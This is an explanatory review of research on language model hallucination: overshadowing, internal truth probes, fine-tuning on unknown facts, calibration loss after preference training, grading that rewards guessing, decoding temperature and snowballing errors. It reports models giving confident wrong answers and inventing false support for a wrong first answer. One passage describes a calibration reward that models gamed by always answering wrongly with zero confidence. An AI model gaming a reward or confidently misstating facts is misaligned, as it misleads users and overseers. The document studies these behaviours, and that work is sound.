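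GPT-4o's answers to a variation on Schrödinger's cat show the effect of L. The thought experiment normally starts with a live cat, but in this version the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. When the question was short, GPT-4o correctly said the cat had no chance of being alive. When the question described the other contents of the box in detail, GPT-4o gave the familiar answer of 50 percent.

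The effect of size can be consistent with the evidence that larger models make fewer errors about rare facts. R includes only errors in which a common answer replaces a rare one, and it was measured using training text built to produce such errors. A larger model could make fewer errors overall while overshadowing causes a larger share of those that remain.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to bring back the overshadowed answer. They hid the neglected word, recorded how likely each answer was without it, and subtracted:

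score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the word)

This favors answers that depend on the neglected word. On artificial test questions, the method raised the accuracy of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters from 21.6 to 49.5 percent. The model had therefore learned the rarer answer to many of these questions, but the common one had kept the model from giving it.

### False answers that look like recall

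A strong association can also make an error hard to detect from inside the model. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but is closely associated with Chicago, so a model may name Chicago as his birthplace. The model may also name a city when asked about a person it has no information on, but that person's name has little effect on which city it gives.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared these errors using 12,293 facts from Wikidata. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average right answer did, they called it an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one.

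Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. For the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 5 percent of answers were right and 1 percent were associated hallucinations. For the most popular, 52 percent were right and 14 percent were associated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations therefore made up 29 percent of the errors about the most popular subjects and about 1 percent of the errors about the least popular.

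The real share of errors that draw on knowledge of the subject may be higher. The cutoff was the average for right answers, so many right answers must have fallen below it. Some of the errors below it probably also depended on the subject, but to a lesser degree.

Cheang and colleagues then tried to tell the wrong answers from the right ones using signals from inside and outside the model. The table gives the AUROC of four signals for Llama 3 8B.

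| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All four signals detected unassociated hallucinations well, but the model's probabilities did not help detect associated ones. On unassociated hallucinations, the subject's popularity alone worked almost as well as the internal signals, and it requires no access to the model. The internal signals may therefore owe much of their success to detecting that a subject is obscure. Training the model to decline also worked better on unassociated hallucinations. The model learned to decline 82 percent of them, but when trained on associated ones, it learned to decline only 33 percent of those.

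Associated hallucinations resemble right answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for their dependence on the subject's name. But they also found similarities that this selection did not guarantee. For example, disrupting the model's state at the subject's name strongly changed its predictions in both cases.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, concluded that models don't encode truthfulness at all. The revised version makes the weaker claim that internal states mainly reflect recall. That fits the results better, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance.

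### Confident errors about facts a model can state

A model may confidently give a wrong answer even when it can give the right one. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated errors that a model makes because it lacks the knowledge from those it makes despite having the answer. Errors of the second kind were common, and different models made them on different questions.

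*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured how confident models are when they make these errors. The researchers chose general-knowledge questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again after an introduction that contained nothing about the answer. In one introduction, the user sounded like a child with a school project. The other was a story about two students taking a test, which said that guessing was better than not answering and included deliberate spelling mistakes.

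The researchers measured confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the main tests, the model's confidence was above that threshold for between 10 and 40 percent of the errors. In one test, about a fifth of a Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had one above 0.9. Gemma 2's 27-billion-parameter model was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

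The confident errors overlapped between the two introductions more than chance would predict, so they were not just noise. Of the confident errors Llama made on TriviaQA questions after at least one of the two introductions, 27 percent occurred after both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4 percent.

First-token probability can exaggerate confidence, because a model may give "The" a high probability as the first word even when the rest of the answer is uncertain. Confident errors still appeared when confidence was measured with semantic entropy, which avoids this problem. But the percentages cover only errors on questions the models can normally answer. Such errors are relatively rare, so the percentages don't show that 10 to 40 percent of all hallucinations are of this kind.

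The introductions also put more text around the words that determine the answer, which increases L in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Overshadowing might therefore explain some of these errors, but neither study tests this.

### Signals of truth inside a model

Other researchers have found more useful information about truth in internal states. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models answer in full sentences and trained probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, these were the AUROC scores for two of the models:

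| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Best score from the model's output confidence | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The internal state therefore contained information about errors that the model's output confidence did not reflect. Orgad and colleagues also found questions that a model usually answered wrongly even though the probe scored the right answer higher. Gekhman and colleagues later measured similar hidden knowledge. However, probes trained on one kind of task often failed on another. A probe trained on factual questions could work on other factual questions but fail at judging whether a film review was positive, so it had not detected a general signal of truth.

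The mix of errors makes these results easier to reconcile with Cheang and colleagues' findings. If 29 percent of errors come from strong associations, as with the most popular subjects in their study, AUROCs of 0.69 for those errors and 0.93 for the rest average out to about 0.86. A probe can therefore do well on a whole test and still miss many of the errors that come from strong associations. This average is only a rough guide, because Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error.

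The timing of the measurement may also matter. Cheang and colleagues appear to have read the model's state just before the answer, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results by reading it at the answer itself. A sign that "Chicago" does not fit the question about Obama's birth may become clear only after the model has written the word.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found evidence consistent with this in 12 models. They trained probes to detect wrong answers, then blocked the flow of information from the question's key words. If a probe's prediction changed, its signal depended on the question. If the prediction stayed the same, the signal came mainly from the answer. In those cases, removing the whole question also changed the prediction little. Signals that depended on the question were more common for popular subjects than for obscure ones,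 and for correct answers than for wrong ones.

For a familiar subject, a probe may need to detect how the answer relates to the question, which it can do only after the model has answered. To test this, researchers could run Orgad and colleagues' probe on the answers that Cheang and colleagues classified as associated hallucinations. If its AUROC stayed near 0.69, strong associations would be making these errors hard to detect even after the model had answered. If it rose to about 0.85, the model's internal state could be used to detect the errors, but only after the model had written the wrong name.

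## How post-training and grading teach models to guess

A model's internal state can contain signs that it lacks a fact, but those signs help a user only if the model then declines to answer. Post-training largely determines whether the model declines, and can also damage its knowledge of facts it learned in pretraining.

### Training on facts the model does not know

The first stage of post-training, called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example answers. These come from people or other models, so some contain facts the model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a common suspicion that such examples teach a model to make things up.

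They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions generated from Wikidata, such as who founded an organization or where a place is. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked it each one 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

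The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes over the examples, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. By 50 passes it had learned everything in the set, and its accuracy had fallen, most of all when the share of unknown facts was large. This formula fitted the results fairly well:

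accuracy (percent) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points of accuracy and learning the unknown half removes about 4.2. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, so learning where places are could cause errors about who founded organizations.

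The model had known some of the lost facts well. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, its accuracy on the best-known test facts was 55.8 percent, down from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point. But fine-tuning can also help. Training on facts that the model answered correctly only some of the time gave 70 percent accuracy on similar facts, compared with 60 percent after training on well-known facts.

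Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping fine-tuning early or by removing examples that contain facts the model doesn't already know. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

### New facts that overwrite old ones

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue instead that new facts interfere with similar facts already in the weights.

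They repeated the experiment with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy showed no such fall when the training set contained no new facts.

To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model were picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, or running out of room to store facts, both kinds should have done similar harm.

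Names that were partly code fell in between. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented places. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal states for the invented names and for real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
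| Name-like, with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

In their simplified model of memory, one training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan by

η × a × ρ

where η is the size of the training step, a depends on the answers, and ρ is the overlap between the internal states for Bergadena and Milan. After enough steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". A code has little overlap with Milan, so learning it barely changes Milan's score.

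Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly, so their experiment explains how a model loses facts but doesn't test whether it guesses more about facts it never had. The comparison also doesn't fully rule out a learned habit of guessing, because a model might learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name but not about codes.

The 15-point loss shrank to about 2 points when training penalized the model for moving its probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

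Ordinary post-training may cause little forgetting even without this penalty. Fine-tuning the smallest model on 15,000 general examples from the Alpaca instruction set left its accuracy on a set of known facts 2.6 points below the pretrained model's. This result is for one small model, but it suggests that forgetting in post-training causes only a minor share of errors about Wikipedia facts.

### What a model says when it does not know

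Fine-tuning also affects how a model responds to questions it can't answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reason that a model has trouble learning the link between an unfamiliar training question and its answer. It can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like, and it should then give answers of that kind to other unfamiliar questions.

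They tested this with Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers approached a 50/50 split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. It still favored the right answer on familiar questions.

The same method can teach a model to abstain. When Kang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions, the model said it more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers at random, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. The examples therefore have to match what a particular model doesn't know, and a set written for one model may teach another to guess.

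Gekhman and colleagues tested this kind of training on a set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replacing the answers to those with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, compared with 43 percent when it answered everything. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 570 to about 224, and right answers fell from 430 to about 363. The training therefore prevented about five wrong answers for every right answer lost.

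Kang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, the reward stage of post-training. They gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model increasingly guessed at unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also scored −3, and increasingly declined them when that response scored 0. If declining scores 0, answering scores better on average only when 2p − 3(1 − p) is above 0, where p is the probability of being right, so p must be above 0.6.

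Long answers are harder to score. Developers often score them with another model, called a reward model, which can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. If it gives high scores to invented claims, training encourages more of them. Kang and colleagues trained a reward model to avoid overestimating scores on unfamiliar subjects, and the language model trained with it wrote more factual biographies.

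### Confidence before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Researchers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N answers into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m. A model that gives every answer with 90 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.3.

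OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 lost calibration during reinforcement learning, and a similar loss occurred in a small open model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three stages of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the last, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The penalty in pretraining and fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies, but DPO's penalty doesn't have this property.

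Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for confident errors in the pretrained and post-trained versions of five models. They asked 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and called an error confident if this was at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

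| Model | Confident errors, pretrained | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, pretrained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

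After post-training, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the models were more confident in general, including when they were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose less, by a factor of 3 to 10, but a user who trusted only the most confident answers would still have been misled far more often than before.

The post-trained models had also received the questions in a chat format, while the pretrained ones had continued a list of examples. To separate the effect of the format from that of changes to the weights, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain text as the pretrained ones. In Mistral 7B, confident errors rose from 63 to 1,630 with the chat format and to 864 without it, so removing the format eliminated about half of the increase. It eliminated about two-thirds in Qwen3 8B and 85 percent in Llama 3 8B. These counts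 don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the weights explain most of the increase.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the counts also differ between tests. For Qwen3 8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main comparison and tenfold in the test of formatting.

Huang and colleagues partly blame direct preference optimization (DPO) for models' confident errors. Its penalty on a pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the sigmoid function, β is a constant, and Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer. The penalty shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training always favors a larger Δ, even if the model has no knowledge to support either answer. Confident errors in Mistral 7B rose from 1,630 after one pass over the preference data to 2,409 after eight. Capping Δ reduced these errors by only 2 percent after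 one pass, but after eight passes the model with the cap made 1,559.

Other results conflict with these. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models of all sizes had a lower ECE than their pretrained versions. Huang and colleagues found that ECE rose after post-training in two Qwen3 models, from 0.04 to 0.40 in the smaller one. The two studies may have used different questions or measures of confidence, but they show that post-training doesn't always make calibration worse.

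The confident errors were most common for subjects of low or moderate popularity, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that this makes guessing the best strategy, because a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. Developers who select for accuracy will therefore tend to select models that guess, even if they don't mean to.

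Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful response gets 3 or 4, while a fair response that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They gave the SimpleQA questions to two OpenAI models, first without extra instructions and then with a statement that wrong answers carried no penalty.

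| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no extra instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no extra instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told there was no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told there was no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without extra instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Its weights hadn't changed, but the share of questions it answered wrongly rose from 21 to 77 percent.

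The results also suggest that GPT-5-mini had tended to decline questions it would have gotten wrong. When it chose which questions to answer, 43 percent of its answers were right, compared with only about 9 percent of the additional answers it gave under the second instruction.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

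p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is above t. The table shows the penalties for four targets, and the average score for a guess that has a 60 percent chance of being right.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a 60 percent guess | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

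(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

Many older tests for hallucination also penalize wrong answers, but they seldom state the penalty to the model. Stating it lets one model do well at every penalty level, because when the model is unsure, it can guess if there is no penalty and decline to answer if the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues also want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because good results elsewhere can easily outweigh a poor result on a separate hallucination test.

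Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's normal answers with its answers under a safeguard, in which the model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, which would discourage a developer from using it. GPT-5, for example, fell from 49 to 42 percent. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

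They report that a different version of the safeguard also helped when the stated penalty was zero. In that version, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

Adoption has been limited. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Artificial Analysis does the same in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Both correspond to a confidence target of 0.5, which is too low when a mistake could hurt someone and too high for casual questions.

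### The limits of abstention

When a model declines to answer, users lose the guesses that would have been right. GPT-5-mini correctly answered another 6 percent of the questions when it had no reason to decline. A model may even decline questions it can usually answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports cases in which a model with documents to consult sometimes declined a question, although more than half of its attempts to answer it were right.

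A stated target lets users choose how cautious a model should be, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state one in real prompts, so developers still have to choose a default.

Whether penalties help also depends on how well the model judges its own confidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Wrong answers that come from strong associations are especially hard to prevent. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline questions that prompt such answers, it declined only a third of the time.

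Still, models have some useful information about their own errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes tests of four reasoning models on four sets of questions. In all 16 combinations, the models declined to answer more often on questions they had answered wrongly than on ones they had answered correctly.

Training may improve this, but it can easily reward the wrong thing. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), two of the rewards appear to have depended only on how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. Accuracy fell to zero under both. A model can earn a perfect score on such a reward by always being wrong and reporting zero confidence, so rewards also have to count right answers.

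Training a model to follow different stated confidence targets has also proved difficult. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues did not produce different behavior at different targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a new one.

Grading explains why a model guesses, but not why it lacks the right answer. Kalai and colleagues' pretraining bound addresses the second question only for facts that are rare in or missing from the training text. If a model declines to answer the Boardwalk question, it avoids saying "the Stone Roses", but the user still doesn't learn that the band was Oasis. A high confidence target can even make the model withhold a right answer that it recalls but is only moderately sure of.

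## How choosing words one at a time creates and spreads errors

When a model answers instead of declining, an unlucky choice of token during decoding can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The rest of the reply may then build on the mistake.

### Greedy choice and sampling

The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.4 comes up four times in ten. A setting called temperature makes sampling more or less random. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, give a formula equivalent to

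p_t(i) = p_i^(1/t) / Σ_j p_j^(1/t)

where p_i is the model's probability for token i and t is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favor the leading tokens more strongly, until sampling becomes the same as greedy decoding near zero. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

Suppose a model is choosing between two one-token answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, so the odds become 0.36 to 0.16 and the leading answer gets 69 percent. The table shows how often the model would be wrong.

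| Decoding | Wrong, if the right answer has 60% | Wrong, if the wrong answer has 60% | Wrong on average, if the model is calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 46% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Temperature 2 | 45% | 55% | 49% |

The last column covers many questions with the same split. If the model is calibrated, its most likely answer is right on 60 percent of them, so greedy decoding gets 40 percent wrong, compared with 48 percent for ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding's errors are all on questions where the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, and changing the temperature can't reverse that order.

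Producing words differently wouldn't necessarily help either. Kalai and colleagues note that their lower bound on errors doesn't depend on next-word prediction, so it would also apply to a calibrated model that produced a whole answer at once.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, chooses from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, both answers in the example would remain. With a threshold of 0.5, only the leading one would, so the result would be the same as greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues proposed the method in 2020 because greedy decoding tended to produce repetitive text.

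Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer. Say a model gives "Oasis" a probability of 0.35, "The Stone Roses" 0.3 and "The Charlatans" 0.2, with the rest spread over other names. The token "The" then has a probability of at least 0.5, so greedy decoding starts with "The" and ends with the Stone Roses. Beam search, which develops several partial answers side by side and compares their total probabilities, would find Oasis.

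### How much randomness a fact withstands

Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that nucleus sampling makes text less factual because it is equally random throughout a sentence. A random choice does more harm near the end, after the subject is named and a particular fact has to follow. Their version narrowed the choice of tokens as each sentence went on.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested how sampling affects the lists that models write. They wrote 95 questions about common knowledge, such as the colors of the Olympic rings, each with no more than 15 right answers, and had models complete a list of 25 items. A model that ran out of right answers could repeat itself or make something up. With Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, raising the temperature reduced repetition but produced more false items and fewer right ones. The same pattern appeared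 with other models and with nucleus sampling.

Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling misses some right answers that the model has little confidence in. If the first token of a right answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at a temperature of 1 picks a different token 49 percent of the time.

Fastowski and colleagues measured how much randomness in word choice it takes for a model to start getting a fact wrong. They gave five models closed-book questions from three sets, one of them based mostly on Wikipedia. For each model and set, they kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of zero. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. A fact's breaking temperature, t_b, is the lowest tested temperature at which fewer than half of the answers are right.

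Their robustness score combines t_b with H, a measure of how uncertain the model was at the start, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for ten equally likely tokens. In its simplest version,

f = (1 − H)(t_b + 1) − H/(t_b + 1) and score = (f + 1)/(f + 2)

The two parts of the score are only loosely related. Facts the model was less certain about tended to break earlier, but the correlation averaged only −0.48 for most models and was −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

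A fact scored 1 if it never broke and at most 0.8 if it did, with 0.8 requiring H at 0 and t_b at 2. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.935, so at least two-thirds of its facts must have survived every temperature tested. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.923, which implies that at least 61 percent did. The smaller Llama models were much more fragile and in some cases lost over 60 percent of their accuracy as the temperature rose.

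Numbers and places were usually the most robust answers, and people's names the least. Fastowski and colleagues suspect this is because a year often takes fewer tokens than a name, which gives the model fewer chances to make an error.

The experiment started with facts that the models got right under greedy decoding, so it could show randomness losing right answers but not recovering them. In the earlier example, it would include the questions where the right answer had a 60 percent probability and exclude those where it had 40 percent. It therefore measures how easily randomness loses right answers, but not how many of a model's errors come from sampling.

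Few hallucinations seem to come from randomness in choosing words, at least in long answers from recent models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 at temperatures of 0 and 1 on questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Its average hallucination rate was 60.0 percent at 0 and 59.6 percent at 1. GLM-4.7, an open model, hallucinated at rates of 77.1 percent and 77.5 percent. Huang and colleagues also found that many confident errors persist across temperatures.

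Users of commercial models often can't choose the temperature. Fan and colleagues could not set it for the GPT models, and Google advises leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

### Changing the probabilities during decoding

If the wrong answer leads, a decoding method can help only by changing the order of the candidates. DoLa, introduced in 2023, tries to do this by comparing a model's last layer with an earlier one. It reads off token probabilities from both and favors tokens that gained the most in between:

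score(y) = log p_last(y) − log p_early(y)

In an invented example, the probability of "the Stone Roses" rises from 0.40 in the early layer to 0.45 in the last, while that of "Oasis" rises from 0.05 to 0.35. Greedy decoding would choose the Stone Roses, but DoLa would choose Oasis, with a score of 1.95 against 0.12. The idea is that common associations appear early, while later layers add more specific facts.

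*What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, an online guide to the research, reports that DoLa improved factuality by 12 to 17 percent without any retraining. The improvement was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. DoLa may therefore help when a model has learned the truth but a familiar falsehood outweighs it. The result is little evidence that DoLa helps with obscure facts, for which the last layer may have nothing to add.

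DoLa's success is also only weak evidence that choosing one token at a time causes errors, because the method still chooses one token at a time, but from different scores. If it corrects an answer, the model's layers contained useful information that its final probabilities did not fully reflect. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar with their probes.

### Committing to an answer too early

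A wrong choice at the start of a reply can lead to more false statements. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime, then explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, flight connections and US senators. GPT-4 began 95.7 percent of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.4 percent that way. GPT-4 answered 16.6 percent of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 39.9 percent correctly.

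These questions are hard to answer in one word. A model does a fixed amount of calculation before each token, which is probably too little to find the answer when the numbers or flight networks are large enough. Once the model has written "Yes" or "No", the text that follows has to continue from that answer. In ordinary writing, an answer is usually followed by reasons that support it, so if the answer is wrong, false support becomes more probable than a correction. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing. GPT-4 occasionally corrected itself partway through a reply.

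The researchers asked the models about each false supporting claim in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false claims, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own. In one case, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator from New Hampshire who studied at the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked separately whether Hale had studied there, it answered no and gave the correct college, Bowdoin.

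Those percentages may overstate what the models knew. The correct answer to the checking questions was always no, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100 percent. A fair test would also measure how often the models accepted true claims of the same kind. The answer about Hale is better evidence of what GPT-4 knew, because it included a fact that contradicted the model's first reply.

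Changing the prompt also supports this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", which usually made the models reason before answering, the models got every senator question right. Their weights hadn't changed, so they already had the facts about the senators. Errors on the other questions became much rarer, but a mistake in an early step could still spread. For example, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, though in a separate conversation it could identify one of the three as nonexistent.

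Error rates were similarly high at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9, probably because the models already gave the wrong first word a high probability. Zhang and colleagues expected nucleus sampling not to help, since it removes unlikely openings, which makes an immediate "Yes" or "No" even more likely. Beam search might help because it keeps several candidate replies, and one that starts differently could end up more probable than one with invented reasons. They couldn't test it because OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

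A short question, such as which band made its debut at the Boardwalk, gives an early error less room to snowball than one that requires searching through a state's senators. But if someone asks whether Oasis first played at the Haçienda and the model starts with "Yes", that wrong word may lead it to invent a date and a support act, even if it could name the Boardwalk when asked directly.

### Why long answers contain more errors

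Long answers would contain more errors even without snowballing, because each claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all N claims are right is q^N.

| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims all right | 50 claims all right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

If each claim has an independent 98 percent chance of being correct, an answer with 50 claims contains one error on average, and 64 percent of such answers contain at least one. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error even though each claim is just as reliable. At GPT-4o's 71 percent precision on LongWiki, ten independent claims would all be correct only about 3 percent of the time.

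Real errors often cluster in the same answer instead of occurring independently. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of one biography wrong but make few mistakes in others. At the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more answers error-free than independent errors would.

Snowballing adds errors to answers that already contain one. If a model gets 2 percent of claims wrong until its first mistake and 10 percent afterward, a 50-claim answer contains about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 if the rate stayed at 2 percent. The share of answers with no errors is 36 percent in both cases, because the rate changes only after a mistake. Counting the answers that contain any error would therefore miss the effect.

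Accuracy can also fall as an answer gets longer because the model runs out of facts. When Ivgi and colleagues had models write lists, right answers almost always came first, then false ones, then repetitions. This order was far too regular to be chance, and it held for every combination of model and question set they tested. The best-known items may be the most probable at the start, leaving only weaker candidates once the model has used them, so the order could arise without early mistakes causing later ones.

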